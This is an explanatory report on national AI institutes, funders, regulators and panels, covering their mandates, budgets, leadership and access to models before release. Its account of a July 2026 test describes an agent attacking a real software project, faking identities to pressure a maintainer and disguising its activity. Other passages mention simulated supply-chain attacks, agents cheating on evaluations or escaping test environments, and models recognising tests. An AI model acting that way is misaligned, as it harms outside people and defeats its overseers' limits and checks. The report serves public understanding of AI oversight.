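# Government and international bodies working on AI safety and alignment

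## What AI alignment is and which public bodies work on it

AI alignment means that an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. The term also refers to research on how to achieve this and check for it. Private companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems. Since late 2023, governments have set up institutes to test those systems, funded alignment research, begun to write rules for developers, and convened scientists to report on the evidence.

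The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, uses a similar definition. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, UK AISI (2026) describes alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", which includes keeping to the limits people have set for it. A system can pursue exactly the task it was given and still be misaligned if it does so in a way its users would have forbidden.

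### A misaligned action

In July 2026 UK AISI ran a routine test of hacking skill. An AI agent, a model that plans and acts over many steps with little human help, had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. Staff ran the test 122 times across seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* records 10 runs in which an agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5, a model built by the US company Anthropic, took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

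Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Institute staff contributed to the behaviour by leaving internet access open and switching off the filters that normally block hacking, and errors in some prompts led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions. The behaviour was not typical. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports it in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

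The attack was at most partly a factual mistake rather than a failure of alignment, even though the model's written reasoning described the maintainer as part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a UK AISI technical report. They replayed the episode in a simulation and added evidence to the agent's notes that the maintainer was a real person. With about four pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 mostly answered, when asked directly, that an attack was out of scope and would harm someone. It still attacked in every replay they observed, even with 16 pieces added. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

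### Misuse and ordinary product safety

If a criminal had asked a model to write the same malicious code, the harm could have been identical, but the problem would have been misuse. Misuse starts with a person's bad intention, and a model that did whatever its user wanted would make it easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts malicious use and loss of control over AI systems in separate categories of risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) also recommends different research for each. For cyber misuse, it recommends faster patching of software flaws and harder tests of hacking ability. For loss of control, it recommends tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

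That last difficulty also separates alignment from ordinary product safety. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI safety to car safety, where a US federal agency crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. This method works because a car behaves the same way in the laboratory as on the road, but AI models increasingly behave differently in tests than in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which is called evaluation awareness, and that a dangerous capability could therefore go undetected before release.

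Many AI failures are closer to ordinary defects, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong because it does not know the date. The attack on the software project was different because it took skill and persistence. Some failures are harder to classify. Casper and Mindermann list sycophancy, a model's habit of affirming a user's harmful beliefs, under mental health and consumer protection, but it could also be called a small alignment failure that affects a great many people.

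### Models, tests and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report by an international group with a largely Chinese writing team, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. Under this definition, the set of models a public body has to watch keeps changing. Models that leave the set stay relevant, since Casper and Mindermann estimate that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier.

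A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as finding software flaws or helping with dangerous chemistry. Testers usually want to measure the most a model can do, so they supply tools and computing time and may ask the developer to turn off its filters. The July 2026 hacking challenge was a capability evaluation that produced evidence about alignment by accident.

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to deceive, exceed its instructions or cause harm when it has the chance. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated scenarios, gave a model a cybersecurity challenge in each, and recorded whether it attacked outsiders unconnected to the challenge. They report results for eight models. UK AISI also ran this kind of test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports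 a higher rate of such attacks than for two earlier OpenAI models. Testing by an outside body before release is called pre-deployment testing.

Safeguards are the training, filters and account checks meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers aim them mainly at misuse, but a filter that blocks hacking can also block a hack that the model starts without being asked. UK AISI therefore switched such filters off to see what GPT-6 Astra would attempt. Good safeguards do not show that a model is aligned, because they may be blocking harmful actions that a misaligned model would otherwise take.

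### Five kinds of public body

The public bodies in this field fall into five kinds, according to their main task.

| Kind of body | Examples | Main task | Can it compel a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI institutes | UK AISI; the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Test frontier models and improve the methods of testing | No. Access depends on voluntary agreements |
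| Research funders | UK Research and Innovation; the US National Science Foundation | Pay universities and other outside researchers | No. They can only attach conditions to their money |
| Regulators and standards bodies | The EU AI Office; the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Supervise developers, or write technical standards | EU AI Office: yes, under the EU AI Act. NIST: no, its AI standards are voluntary |
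| Networks of governments | The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Compare test methods and run joint tests | No |
| Scientific panels | The *International AI Safety Report*; the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Summarise the evidence for governments | No |

Only one body in the table has legal power over an AI developer. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to require some practices by law.

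National AI institutes are the newest kind of public body working on alignment. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, describes the earliest ones, in Britain, the United States and Japan, as technical government bodies that focus on model evaluations, research, standards and international coordination. Their influence comes from their expertise and from companies' willingness to give them access, so the US institute's mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, refers to voluntary agreements with developers and calls the institute industry's "primary point of contact" within the government.

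Funders mostly support AI research in general, of which alignment is a small part. The clearest exception is the Alignment Project, a grant fund that UK AISI leads. The UK government's July 2025 announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, lists the fund's backers, including two British public funders (UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), Canada's AI safety institute, several charities and two companies (Amazon Web Services and Anthropic).

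*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), a proposal for an African institute, lists ten members of the International Network: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The scientific panels have wider participation. For example, over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. Its independent writers have full discretion over the text and make no specific policy recommendations.

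The five kinds describe tasks better than they describe organisations. UK AISI tests models, runs a grant fund, belongs to the International Network and helps staff the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. CAISI sits inside NIST, a standards body. Anyone judging a public body therefore has to specify which task they mean, because a body that tests models well may fund research poorly.

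Independent research organisations work alongside the public bodies. These non-governmental groups, often charities, study or test models they did not build. They have no legal powers and depend on developers or governments for access. After the July 2026 incident, Anthropic, which made the model, and UK AISI, which ran the test, each published an analysis. Because both had something at stake, UK AISI also gave the records to METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate review.

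### From Bletchley to the new names

The present bodies originated at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments there declared that frontier AI poses particular risks, including misuse, loss of control and threats to cybersecurity, and they commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. That month, Britain founded its AI Safety Institute and the United States announced its own within NIST. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and exchange staff.

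At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a group of governments agreed to link their institutes in an international network. The network first met in November 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The British and American institutes published joint pre-deployment tests of an Anthropic model that month and of an OpenAI model in December.

Public bodies began dropping "safety" from their names in 2025. Neither Britain nor the United States signed the statement of the Paris summit that February, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute the same month. The US institute took no part in Paris, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June the institute instead became the Center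 for AI Standards and Innovation. A few days earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had explained the approach by saying "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The international network also replaced "safety" with "measurement" in its name. The US centre took its present name in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

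It is less clear how much the work changed along with the wording. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* treats the British renaming as a move from broad AI safety to narrower national security concerns. The institute's output only partly fits that reading. After the renaming, UK AISI published its first dedicated study of misalignment in frontier models and launched the Alignment Project, which had chosen 60 pieces of research to fund by February 2026. The narrowing is easier to see in the United States. NIST directs CAISSI towards "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and the centre's mission statement does not mention alignment. The statement's closest related duty is to look for backdoors and other covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems, which treats hidden misbehaviour as something a foreign state might plant. CAISSI's research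 blog includes work on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, but ABC News reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

### The share of alignment in the work

Most public bodies spend more effort on what models can do, and on security, than on alignment. This is true even of UK AISI, which does more on alignment than most. By a rough count of titles, nine of the about forty posts on its blog between February and October 2026 dealt with cyberattack or cyberdefence skills. Five or six dealt directly with whether models behave as intended or with grants for research on that question, and a few more covered related matters such as monitoring. Titles are a crude measure of effort, but the ranking of topics is probably right. Many other countries do little testing of any kind. The World Internet Conference, which assessed 24 countries using public information up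 to August 2026, found most of them better prepared in institutions and organisation than in technical safety and evaluation.

The imbalance is understandable. Ministers can follow the result of a hacking test, because the model either reached the protected data or did not, and governments already employ people who understand cyberattacks and chemical weapons. An alignment test measures how often a model misbehaves in an artificial setting, which the model may recognise as artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their study for this reason. When the Alignment Project began, Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, called alignment one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time".

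## Setting up a national AI institute

A government that sets up an AI institute has to decide what the institute is for, which department houses it, whether a law backs it, how much it can spend, whom it can hire, who leads it and who decides what it publishes. Britain and the United States both placed their institutes inside existing departments and gave them no power over companies. By late 2026, UK AISI was publishing unwelcome findings about American models. CAISSI, the US institute, had about an eighth of UK AISI's funding and no permanent director, and it had published no assessment of an American model since June 2026.

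### Mandate

A government can give its institute a short list of national security risks or a wider brief that includes how models behave. A short list is easier to defend to a finance ministry, and the government already employs people who understand the subjects on it. A wider brief lets the institute follow the risks as they change, but the institute will spend money on questions that may have no clear answer for years.

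Britain chose the wider brief and kept most of it when it renamed the institute. UK AISI's research agenda, published in May 2025, covers both risks and remedies. Separate teams study cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, criminal misuse, models that act autonomously, and how models influence people and society. Other teams work on safeguards, alignment, and control, which means ways to limit the damage a misaligned model could do.

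The US centre has both a security role and a commercial one. According to NIST, it tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but it must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help secure US dominance of international standards. The five focus areas that NIST (2026) presented in March also combine security and commercial aims, and none covers whether American models do what their developers intend. They are the adoption of AI across the US economy, an international environment that favours American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries.

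A body that promotes an industry has a reason to be lenient when it tests that industry's products. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. CAISI is not a regulator, so its conflict is milder, but an unfavourable test result for an American model would still be awkward for a body that also promotes the American industry.

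Events can widen an institute's mandate without anyone rewriting it. In October 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke out of several companies' tests, CAISSI published guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the definition separates misalignment from misuse much as alignment researchers do.

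The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. They include monitoring agents for unexpected activity, checking that the monitors work, strengthening containment before an agent resumes, and notifying the government. The guidance is the closest CAISSI has come to alignment work, but it treats a misbehaving agent as a security problem to contain, and none of the ten headings concerns training agents to stay within their limits.

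### Host department

UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its results can reach a minister quickly. The department also oversees public research funding and the government's AI supercomputers, which puts the institute close to money and computing power. The drawback is that the department also seeks investment from the companies whose models the institute tests.

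CAISI is part of NIST, a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. NIST has a long scientific reputation and no habit of punishing companies, which helps an institute that has to ask developers for access. NIST also helps write standards, which makes it easier for a good test method to come into general use. When the Trump administration remade the institute in June 2025, NIST announced that the centre would stay at NIST. But a centre within a departmental agency has little political weight, and its duties include coordinating with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, all of which are far larger.

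An institute can also be housed in a security secretariat, as in France. A secretariat can handle classified evidence but may be slow to publish. A university or state laboratory, as in Singapore and South Korea, can hire scientists on academic terms but is further from the officials who need its results. The EU placed the work in the body that enforces its AI law, which gives testers legal backing but creates a risk that companies will hand over only what the law requires.

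In 2026, the White House removed the director of the US centre at NIST and halted the centre's reports, despite NIST's reputation. This is evidence against the common argument that a technical host keeps an institute out of politics.

### Legal basis

Ministers created UK AISI without legislation. It began in April 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million of initial funding and became a permanent institute seven months later, which is fast for a government body. But without legislation, UK AISI has no statutory powers. It cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or fine a developer, and a future minister could close it without a vote in Parliament.

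The American institute has an equally thin legal basis, which has already allowed the executive branch, acting alone, to rename it twice. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to the institute's creation, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The institute survived, but the Commerce Secretary gave it a new name and mission that June. The second renaming followed from the "Super Intelligence" order, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September.

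A statute would make such changes harder. It could also set the institute's duties, give it its own budget line and protect its right to publish. But legislation is slow, and a law that lists an AI institute's tasks in detail may be out of date soon after it passes.

A bill in Congress would put the centre into law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and four colleagues introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on 18 June, and the House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

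The bill had gone no further by early December. The American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), shows the committee vote of 25 June as the last action. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers have passed it by then. The unanimous vote suggests that there is little opposition to the idea of the centre. But Obernolte has also included the centre in a wider proposal, the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would override many state AI laws. Overriding state laws is much more contested, and the centre could be delayed for a long time if it comes to depend on the wider draft.

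### Budget

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the US centre for the 2026 fiscal year. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, that is about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million. This is consistent with UK AISI's own 2025 figure of £66 million a year. UK AISI also has priority access to the government's supercomputers, which its budget does not fully reflect.

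The difference matters because the main costs of testing are people and computing time. If one technical employee costs $300,000 a year, counting salary, benefits and equipment, $10 million pays for 33 people and leaves almost nothing for running the models, for contractors, or for studies in which volunteers attempt a task with and without AI help. CAISI nevertheless works on American and Chinese models, security guidance, technical standards and advice to other agencies. It also has an agreement to help evaluate the AI systems that federal agencies buy, according to NIST.

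Obernolte called his bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, Roll Call reported, and acknowledged that nobody could yet say how much the centre needs. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure. The centre would have about a quarter of UK AISI's budget at $20 million, and somewhat more than UK AISI's budget at $100 million. Either figure would only authorise spending up to that limit, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

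At least one of the tested companies, OpenAI, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, ABC News reported. Developers have reason to want this, because an overstretched tester is slow and makes mistakes, and both can harm a developer more than a thorough test would.

### Staff and pay

An institute that tests frontier models needs people who could work for the companies that build them, and those companies pay several times what a civil servant earns. To compete, UK AISI adds an allowance to ordinary civil service pay. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, with the allowance making up around half of the highest salaries. This is still well below what the large AI companies offer, so the institute also relies on people who want early access to unreleased models or who think the work is important. It had more than 100 technical staff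 that year.

Ordinary US federal pay scales stop at a little under $200,000, so special hiring rules matter more there. The House bill would let the centre hire "critical technical experts" but caps their number. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap and withdrew that one too, again because nobody knew the right number. The cap could matter as much as the budget for a small institute, since the centre cannot use extra money well without people who know how to test these systems.

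Recruiting from AI companies creates conflicts of interest. A tester who came from a developer may own shares in it, hope to return, or resent it. Excluding such people would rule out many of those who know how the models work, so most institutes have to manage these conflicts by requiring disclosure, restricting shareholdings, and temporarily barring staff from assessing a former employer's models.

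### Leadership

Britain divided the leadership of its institute. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce that became the institute, while career officials ran it day to day and researchers from AI companies led the technical work. This arrangement makes it less clear who is responsible, but the institute can keep its direction when one leader leaves.

In February 2024 the Biden administration named Elizabeth Kelly director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute and Elham Tabassi, a NIST scientist, its chief technology officer (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). Kelly left a year later, soon after the change of president.

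In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had a research background in the field and had worked at Anthropic, became the centre's director. The White House removed him after four days, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication *Transformer* ("CAISI" was the centre's name at the time). The article links the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. If that is right, a former employer's political standing can disqualify the candidates who best understand frontier models.

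Chris Fall replaced Burns the same month. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and held senior posts in naval research, so he had more experience managing government science than testing AI models. He resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which broke the news, reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as the centre's acting director. Raman had taken office at NIST only three weeks earlier.

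Accounts of Fall's departure differ. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cites press reports that the White House forced out both Fall and Burns. The lack of a ready successor makes the official version harder to believe. In July, officials said they expected to name one within weeks, but the centre still had no permanent director in November.

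### Who decides what the institute publishes

An institute has good reasons to withhold some of its findings. A detailed report on a model's hacking skill can help attackers, and developers may share more if they know their trade secrets are safe. But publication is the main way for outsiders to judge an institute's work, and a developer has more reason to fix a problem that the public knows about. The usual compromise is to publish the conclusions and hold back dangerous or confidential details. Someone must still decide what to hold back, and that could be the institute's scientists, its department, or the head of government's office.

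UK AISI publishes under its own name and has released findings that embarrassed both a developer and itself. The clearest example is its report on its own hacking test of July 2026. It has no legal guarantee of its freedom to publish, which ministers could restrict.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that in June 2026 Trump administration officials directed the US government's AI-testing centre to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government put a new executive order on AI into effect. The article relies on unnamed sources quoted in *The Wall Street Journal*. It also describes a dispute inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models before release and how much of that work the public should see.

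Objections came from both parties. On 30 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios, asking for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that the centre's evaluations help to identify weaknesses in Chinese models. He evidently thought the decision lay with these officials rather than with the Commerce Department, which houses the centre.

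The halt was less complete than some coverage suggests. The centre finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 8 July, and CAISI (2026) published the main findings, including that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable openly downloadable model when it was released. Later that month the centre released a joint study with Britain of another Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Work on a third, GLM-5.3, followed in August. The centre has also continued to publish guidance, including the October document on incidents and, in November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The November document is a draft on measuring how much a model's help improves what a person can do, and it invited comments until February 2027.

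However, none of the model assessments that NIST lists after June concerns an American system. Coverage of Chinese models has narrowed too. In August, Khanna complained that the centre was refusing to publish its findings on how those models manipulate content. The centre can still publish methods and results about foreign competitors, but public evidence about the models that most Americans use has disappeared, and nobody outside the government can tell whether its tests of those models found anything wrong.

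### Moving the centre closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site *The Information*. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The centre legally remains part of the Commerce Department.

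The best argument for the change is that it would improve coordination. A White House official told *The Information* that problems in working with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where decisions on AI are made. The centre's work depends on agencies that NIST cannot direct, and the Pentagon answers the White House faster than it answers a NIST unit. Supporters also expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. The funding argument is the weakest because Congress sets the budget, but White House support could still help, since an administration that wants a bigger centre can ask Congress for one.

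Critics fear that political staff will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. ABC News quotes Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who wants "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to do this work. Scientists may also choose safer questions or soften their own conclusions if they know their findings will pass through a political office, and no outsider could detect it. The two former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, which suggests that people close to the centre already see some risk in speaking openly.

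So far there is public evidence that officials suppressed reports, but none that they changed a result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before the October report, which would be around April, the month the White House removed Burns. The halt to public reports came two months later. The White House therefore controlled the centre's leadership and publications well before any staff were due to move, so sending them back to NIST would not by itself restore the centre's independence. A legal duty to publish and a fixed term for the director would do more, wherever the staff are based.

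The move also seems unlikely to fix the coordination problem, because the White House has since added another coordinator. On 4 October Trump named four people to lead a new Super Intelligence Force: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) describes its job as coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and others. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and at its launch it had no budget and no legal authority.

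The Force tests no models, and neither Kratsios nor Cairncross is among its leaders. A developer with a problem to report could therefore reasonably go to CAISSI, to either of the two officials who oversee it, or to the Force. Reporting to the Force carries a particular risk because Ferguson's commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the independent evaluator METR over agents that escaped their test environments. Companies will probably be careful about what they volunteer to a coordinating body when one of its leaders may use the information against them.

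### How other countries have done it

Most other governments spend much less than Britain and have built on existing organisations. The table gives each institute's host and origin, with a rough judgement of its alignment work based on its founding remit and main projects.

| Country | Institute and host | Origin | Alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute, run from the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a state-backed body, with several ministries taking part | February 2024 | Little. Mainly guides to safety testing |
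| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory | November 2024 | Some. Its founding remit includes loss of control |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute, at the Digital Trust Centre of Nanyang Technological University | May 2024, when the government gave an existing centre the role | Some. Research on testing and safe model design |
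| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, in the federal industry department, with research run partly through the charity CIFAR | November 2024, with C$50 million over five years | Yes. Funds research and backs the Alignment Project |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Announced November 2025, to start in 2026 | Not prominent in its founding remit, which is to monitor and test AI and advise the government |
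| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, a hub linking universities and other partners under the electronics and IT ministry | Announced January 2025 | Little. Projects on bias, deepfakes and privacy |
| France | INESIA, a partnership of existing bodies that the national security secretariat and the economy ministry steer | January 2025, with no new legal entity | Little. Mainly evaluation and security |
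| European Union | EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | 2024 | Some. Its code of practice for developers covers loss of control |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks | February 2025 | Yes, but through its members' own research |

Canada shows how an institute with a small budget can support alignment research. Its C$50 million works out at C$10 million a year, less than CAISSI receives. That is too little to test every frontier model, but university grants need few government staff. By joining the British fund, Canada could also contribute without building its own programme.

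Giving an existing body a new role, as Singapore did, avoids the months that a new organisation spends on hiring and finding offices, but the body also brings its old priorities. The partners in France's institute, INESIA, include the national cybersecurity agency, computer science institute and metrology laboratory, and INESIA emphasises security and measurement, as one would expect. A network like India's or China's costs even less, but nobody in it can easily order the members to drop their own projects and test a new model at short notice.

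CnAISDA also has a different purpose, which is to give foreign institutes and researchers a Chinese counterpart to talk to. Its members, which include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, continue their own work, and some build large models as well as study their safety. These members have expertise that most national institutes struggle to hire, but they cannot test their own systems independently. China's regulators are separate from the network, so its output is weak evidence of how closely the Chinese state supervises AI.

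Because the EU AI Office has legal powers, it needs lawyers and enforcement staff as well as engineers. Commission hiring rules make it hard for the Office to match even British pay for technical specialists.

### Signs that an institute is failing

A vacant directorship is the easiest sign of trouble to see. Any institute can lose a director, so how long the post stays empty and why matter more than the departure itself. An acting head who also runs the parent agency can keep the office open but has little time to argue for money, recruit senior scientists or resist a minister. In the United States, one director lasted four days and the next lasted three months, so a good outside candidate now has to consider whether the job is worth taking.

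Staff losses are harder to measure because institutes rarely publish them. An institute's total staff numbers can hold steady even as it loses the team of five that built its cyber tests, who may be impossible to replace within a year. A funder should ask how many people could still run each main type of test without help. CAISSI has had departures, and its budget is so small that it can have few people to spare in any speciality.

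Checking an institute's publications for what is missing is more useful than counting them, because an institute in trouble can keep producing guidance, workshop summaries and assessments of foreign models. Warning signs include a type of report that stops without explanation, results that always favour domestic companies, and long delays between a model's release and the institute's findings.

Loss of access may be the most serious failure and the hardest to confirm. Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without giving a reason. The agreements may well have continued, since Reuters wrote in October that the centre had a role in the government's plan for testing models before deployment. Developers' documents offer a partial check, because they often name the outside bodies that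 tested a new model. If a national institute stops appearing in them, it has either lost access or agreed to stay silent about its work, and its funders should find out which.

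## Getting access to AI models before release

Once a model is on sale, an institute can test it by opening an account. Before release, testers need the developer's help, which neither British law nor US federal law requires. Five American companies have agreed to let the US government test their models early, and UK AISI has similar access. In June 2026 the US government forced one of those companies to withdraw two models it had already launched, which gave developers a reason to cooperate that is not in the agreements.

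### What testers need from a developer

A set of automated hacking tasks may run in days, but a study with human volunteers can take weeks. A tester with only a few days of access will drop the slow studies and have no chance to rerun a surprising result. Late findings also have less effect, because by then the developer has a launch date and may have promised the model to customers.

Testers also need a version of the model without its safeguards. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 hacking tasks and solves eight of the other ten. A tester with only the safeguarded version will record a success rate of 8%, although the model's real skill may be closer to 80%. The difference matters because a user may later find a way around the refusals. Testers need the safeguarded version as well, to measure how hard that is. It should be the version the developer will release, since late changes in training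 can alter how a model behaves.

Testers can better interpret a model's behavior if they have the developer's internal documents on how it trained the model, the results of its own tests and which filters will run at launch. Without these, a tester cannot rule out that the test questions were in the training data and that a high score reflects only memorization. Missing records do the most harm to alignment tests. UK AISI could investigate why Mythos 5 attacked a real software project because it had the model's written reasoning, but some developers show ordinary customers only a summary of their models' reasoning.

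Developers will not give testers access to unreleased models without rules on secrecy. Such a model is very valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. If the tester's security is poor, the developer will withhold the most sensitive material and the tests will be less thorough.

The interests of developers and testers differ most over publication. If a developer can veto publication, the public will see mostly favourable results, which can be worse than seeing none. A workable compromise gives the developer a fixed period to check a draft for trade secrets and factual errors, and leaves the conclusions to the tester.

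### The American agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first US agreements, covering major new models before and after release, in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to match the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

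NIST has described the terms only in outline. The centre may test models before and after release. It can do some testing in classified settings, where testers can use intelligence about real threats. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, though this is apparently not guaranteed. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that the centre convenes. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

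That is a substantial record for such a small body, but outsiders cannot judge most of it. NIST's announcement does not state how many days testers get, which documents they see or whether a developer can object to publication. It is also unclear what happens after a bad result, though NIST's reference to "voluntary product improvements" suggests that the developer decides. Meta, which also builds large models, is not among the five companies.

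### How Britain gets access without a law

UK AISI has no right to see a model, so it relies on developers' promises and on being useful to them. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, several leading developers agreed to let governments test their next models before release, but the promise was not legally binding. A developer that keeps it gets skilled testers, a government's knowledge of how attackers work, and outside evidence that it takes safety seriously. When the US government acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, Anthropic cited such evidence in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which said that UK AISI, the US government and private testers had spent weeks attacking the model's safeguards before launch.

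UK AISI has some leverage over developers, but only those that want its endorsement, which it keeps credible by publishing unwelcome findings as well. This leverage doesn't prevent another government from interfering. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Stan (2026) reported the request in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* and quoted the justification, "Because they're American companies".

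If American reviewers use most of the time before launch, British testers may get only the last few days. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but this would not easily solve the problem, because a developer facing demands from both governments might delay its British launch.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to design a review process for the most capable models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) lead the work.

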